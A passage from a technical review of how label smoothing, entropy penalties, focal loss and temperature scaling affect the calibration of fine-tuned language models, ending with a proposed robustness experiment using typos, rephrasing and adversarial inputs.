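Wang, Shi and colleagues traced overconfidence to examples the model already knows. When they tuned Llama3-8B on such examples, test accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising. On unfamiliar facts, accuracy and confidence rose together. They therefore applied label smoothing or an entropy penalty only to examples with a low loss, since applying either to all examples lowered accuracy.

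The next table gives ECE after tuning on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. The last two test sets are subjects from MMLU.

| Test set | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, scaled | Smoothing on known examples | Entropy penalty on known examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (familiar) | 11.2 | 9.9 | 2.5 | 7.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 18.0 | 15.9 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Business | 18.4 | 16.1 | 9.8 | 3.8 |
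| Psychology | 23.4 | 21.3 | 14.8 | 9.5 |

Both losses clearly beat temperature scaling, but the scaling result is suspiciously weak. A well-fitted temperature should remove most of the average overconfidence on familiar data, but this one removed barely a tenth of the ECE. ECE with the entropy penalty was also erratic. On ARC-Challenge, it was 7.2 points at β = 0.1 but more than 15 at both 0.075 and 0.125. The low value at 0.1 looks more like chance or unstable training than a real optimum.

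*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much less favourable results. The study used four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that developers had already trained on human preferences, which often makes models overconfident. On familiar multiple-choice questions, temperature scaling reduced ECE to between 2 and 6 points and beat label smoothing on three of the four models. Under a domain shift, scaling improved calibration for two models and worsened it for the other two. It raised the Llama model's ECE from 17.8 to 25.1 points.

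In the same shifted test, an entropy penalty lowered ECE for three of the four models. For Mistral-7B, it also cut accuracy from 60% to 44%. Jin and colleagues did not test label smoothing there, saying that their tuning data, Alpaca, had no multiple-choice labels. However, Huang, Lu and Zeng had applied label smoothing to Alpaca's tokens.

Label smoothing made calibration much worse on open questions. Models tuned with it on one set of trivia questions and tested on another had an ECE of 30 to 100 points, compared with 5 to 14 for the original models. Confidence was the share of sampled answers with the same meaning. An ECE of 100 points means that every answer was wrong and had full confidence, so a model with that score must have been broken, not just badly calibrated.

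Label smoothing gives some probability to absurd tokens, which could do harm when answers are sampled. A model that fits its targets exactly at α = 0.1 would draw a random token about once in ten steps, and 65% of ten-token answers would contain at least one. That could explain wrong answers, but not why the samples agreed with one another. The training recipe is another possible cause, because smoothing on multiple-choice data lowered these models' accuracy on general benchmarks by about 14 to 16 points.

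The comparison also lacks a model fine-tuned with plain cross-entropy. Without one, no one can separate the effect of label smoothing or the entropy penalty from that of further training.

#### The exploration bonus

In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. Developers often add an entropy bonus to keep those answers varied. Like the calibration penalty, this bonus encourages higher entropy, but it has a different purpose and acts on text the model has generated, not on labelled examples. Papers may call either one "entropy regularisation". The term can also refer to lowering entropy, as in *Entropy Regularization* (2026), which does this during supervised fine-tuning on verified solutions.

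The bonus can still affect calibration. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares strengths of −0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.002. Overconfidence was greatest at −0.001, where training pushed entropy down, and fell with each increase in strength. Because the models were trained by reward, this result doesn't show how the penalty affects calibration in supervised fine-tuning.

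### Typing errors, rephrasing and attacks

A search found no study that compares the three losses in generative language models when inputs contain typos, are rephrased or are adversarial. The evidence is thinnest for focal loss, for which the search found no calibration results at all in a model fine-tuned to answer questions. *Influences on LLM Calibration* (2025) uses focal loss only to train a separate model that judges the answers.

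Some studies that do not compare losses still show how to test models on corrupted inputs. Delaunay added typing errors and other harmless changes to the inputs of five models and measured ECE, Brier score and ranking. Typing errors at a rate of 20% raised the smallest model's ECE by about 3 points, though the uncertainty interval included zero. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) covers rates of 10%, 40% and 70% but measures only accuracy. The accuracy of Qwen models barely fell on language inference at the 10% rate, but on mathematics it fell from about 40% to 27% at the 70% rate.

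*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) examines the confidence that a model states in words or numbers. Attacks raised GPT-4's ECE in most cases and disrupted how its stated confidence ranked right and wrong answers. None of the three losses acts directly on such statements.

### What the mechanisms predict

| Finding in classifiers | Expected in language models? | Evidence so far |
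|---|---|---|
| A temperature fitted on familiar data can fail under shift | Yes, since one number still has to fit different conditions | It worsened two of four models |
| Label smoothing lowers confidence by a fixed amount | Not for option confidence, because the smoothed share goes to other tokens | The gains on MMLU varied widely |
| Label smoothing damages the ranking of errors | Probably for tokens, since the extra push on the largest logit barely depends on vocabulary size | None |
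| Focal loss flattens ambiguous predictions | Yes, since its gradient factor is the same | More varied text, but no calibration results |
| Lower confidence makes attacks on confidence more harmful | Yes for options, since an attacker can close a small logit gap more easily | None |

### The missing experiment

The test could use two models from one family with the same vocabulary but different hidden sizes, such as the 1- and 8-billion-parameter Llama3 models. Researchers would tune each on the same instruction data with cross-entropy, focal loss, label smoothing and an entropy penalty, using five random seeds, for a total of 40 training runs at one strength per loss. They should choose γ, α and β so that the three modified losses give the same mean option confidence on clean validation questions. Otherwise the comparison would mostly show which loss had the strongest setting.

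All runs need the same number of training steps, with results reported at several points during training, because *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that one extra epoch can considerably change the quality of confidence scores.

The test questions would come in these versions:

- clean;
- with typing errors in 10%, 20%, 40% and 70% of the words;
- rephrased, with people checking that the answer is still the same;
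- translated into several languages;
- attacked, separately for each trained model, with some attacks aimed at the answer and others only at the confidence.

For each version, the researchers would report accuracy, ECE, Brier score, and mean confidence on right and on wrong answers. They would also report AUROC and the error rate among the most confident tenth of answers, to measure how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. With 14,000 questions, that tenth has 1,400 answers, so an error rate of 5% has a standard error of about 0.6 points. A doubling of the error rate, like the one label smoothing caused on photographs and sketches, would be easy to see.

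The experiments would compute every metric before and after fitting a temperature on clean questions. If cross-entropy with that temperature matched the other losses at every rate of typing errors, the other losses would only be lowering confidence. A smaller set of open-ended questions, scored by the meaning of sampled answers, would show whether label smoothing itself breaks generation or whether the collapse on trivia questions came from one training recipe.
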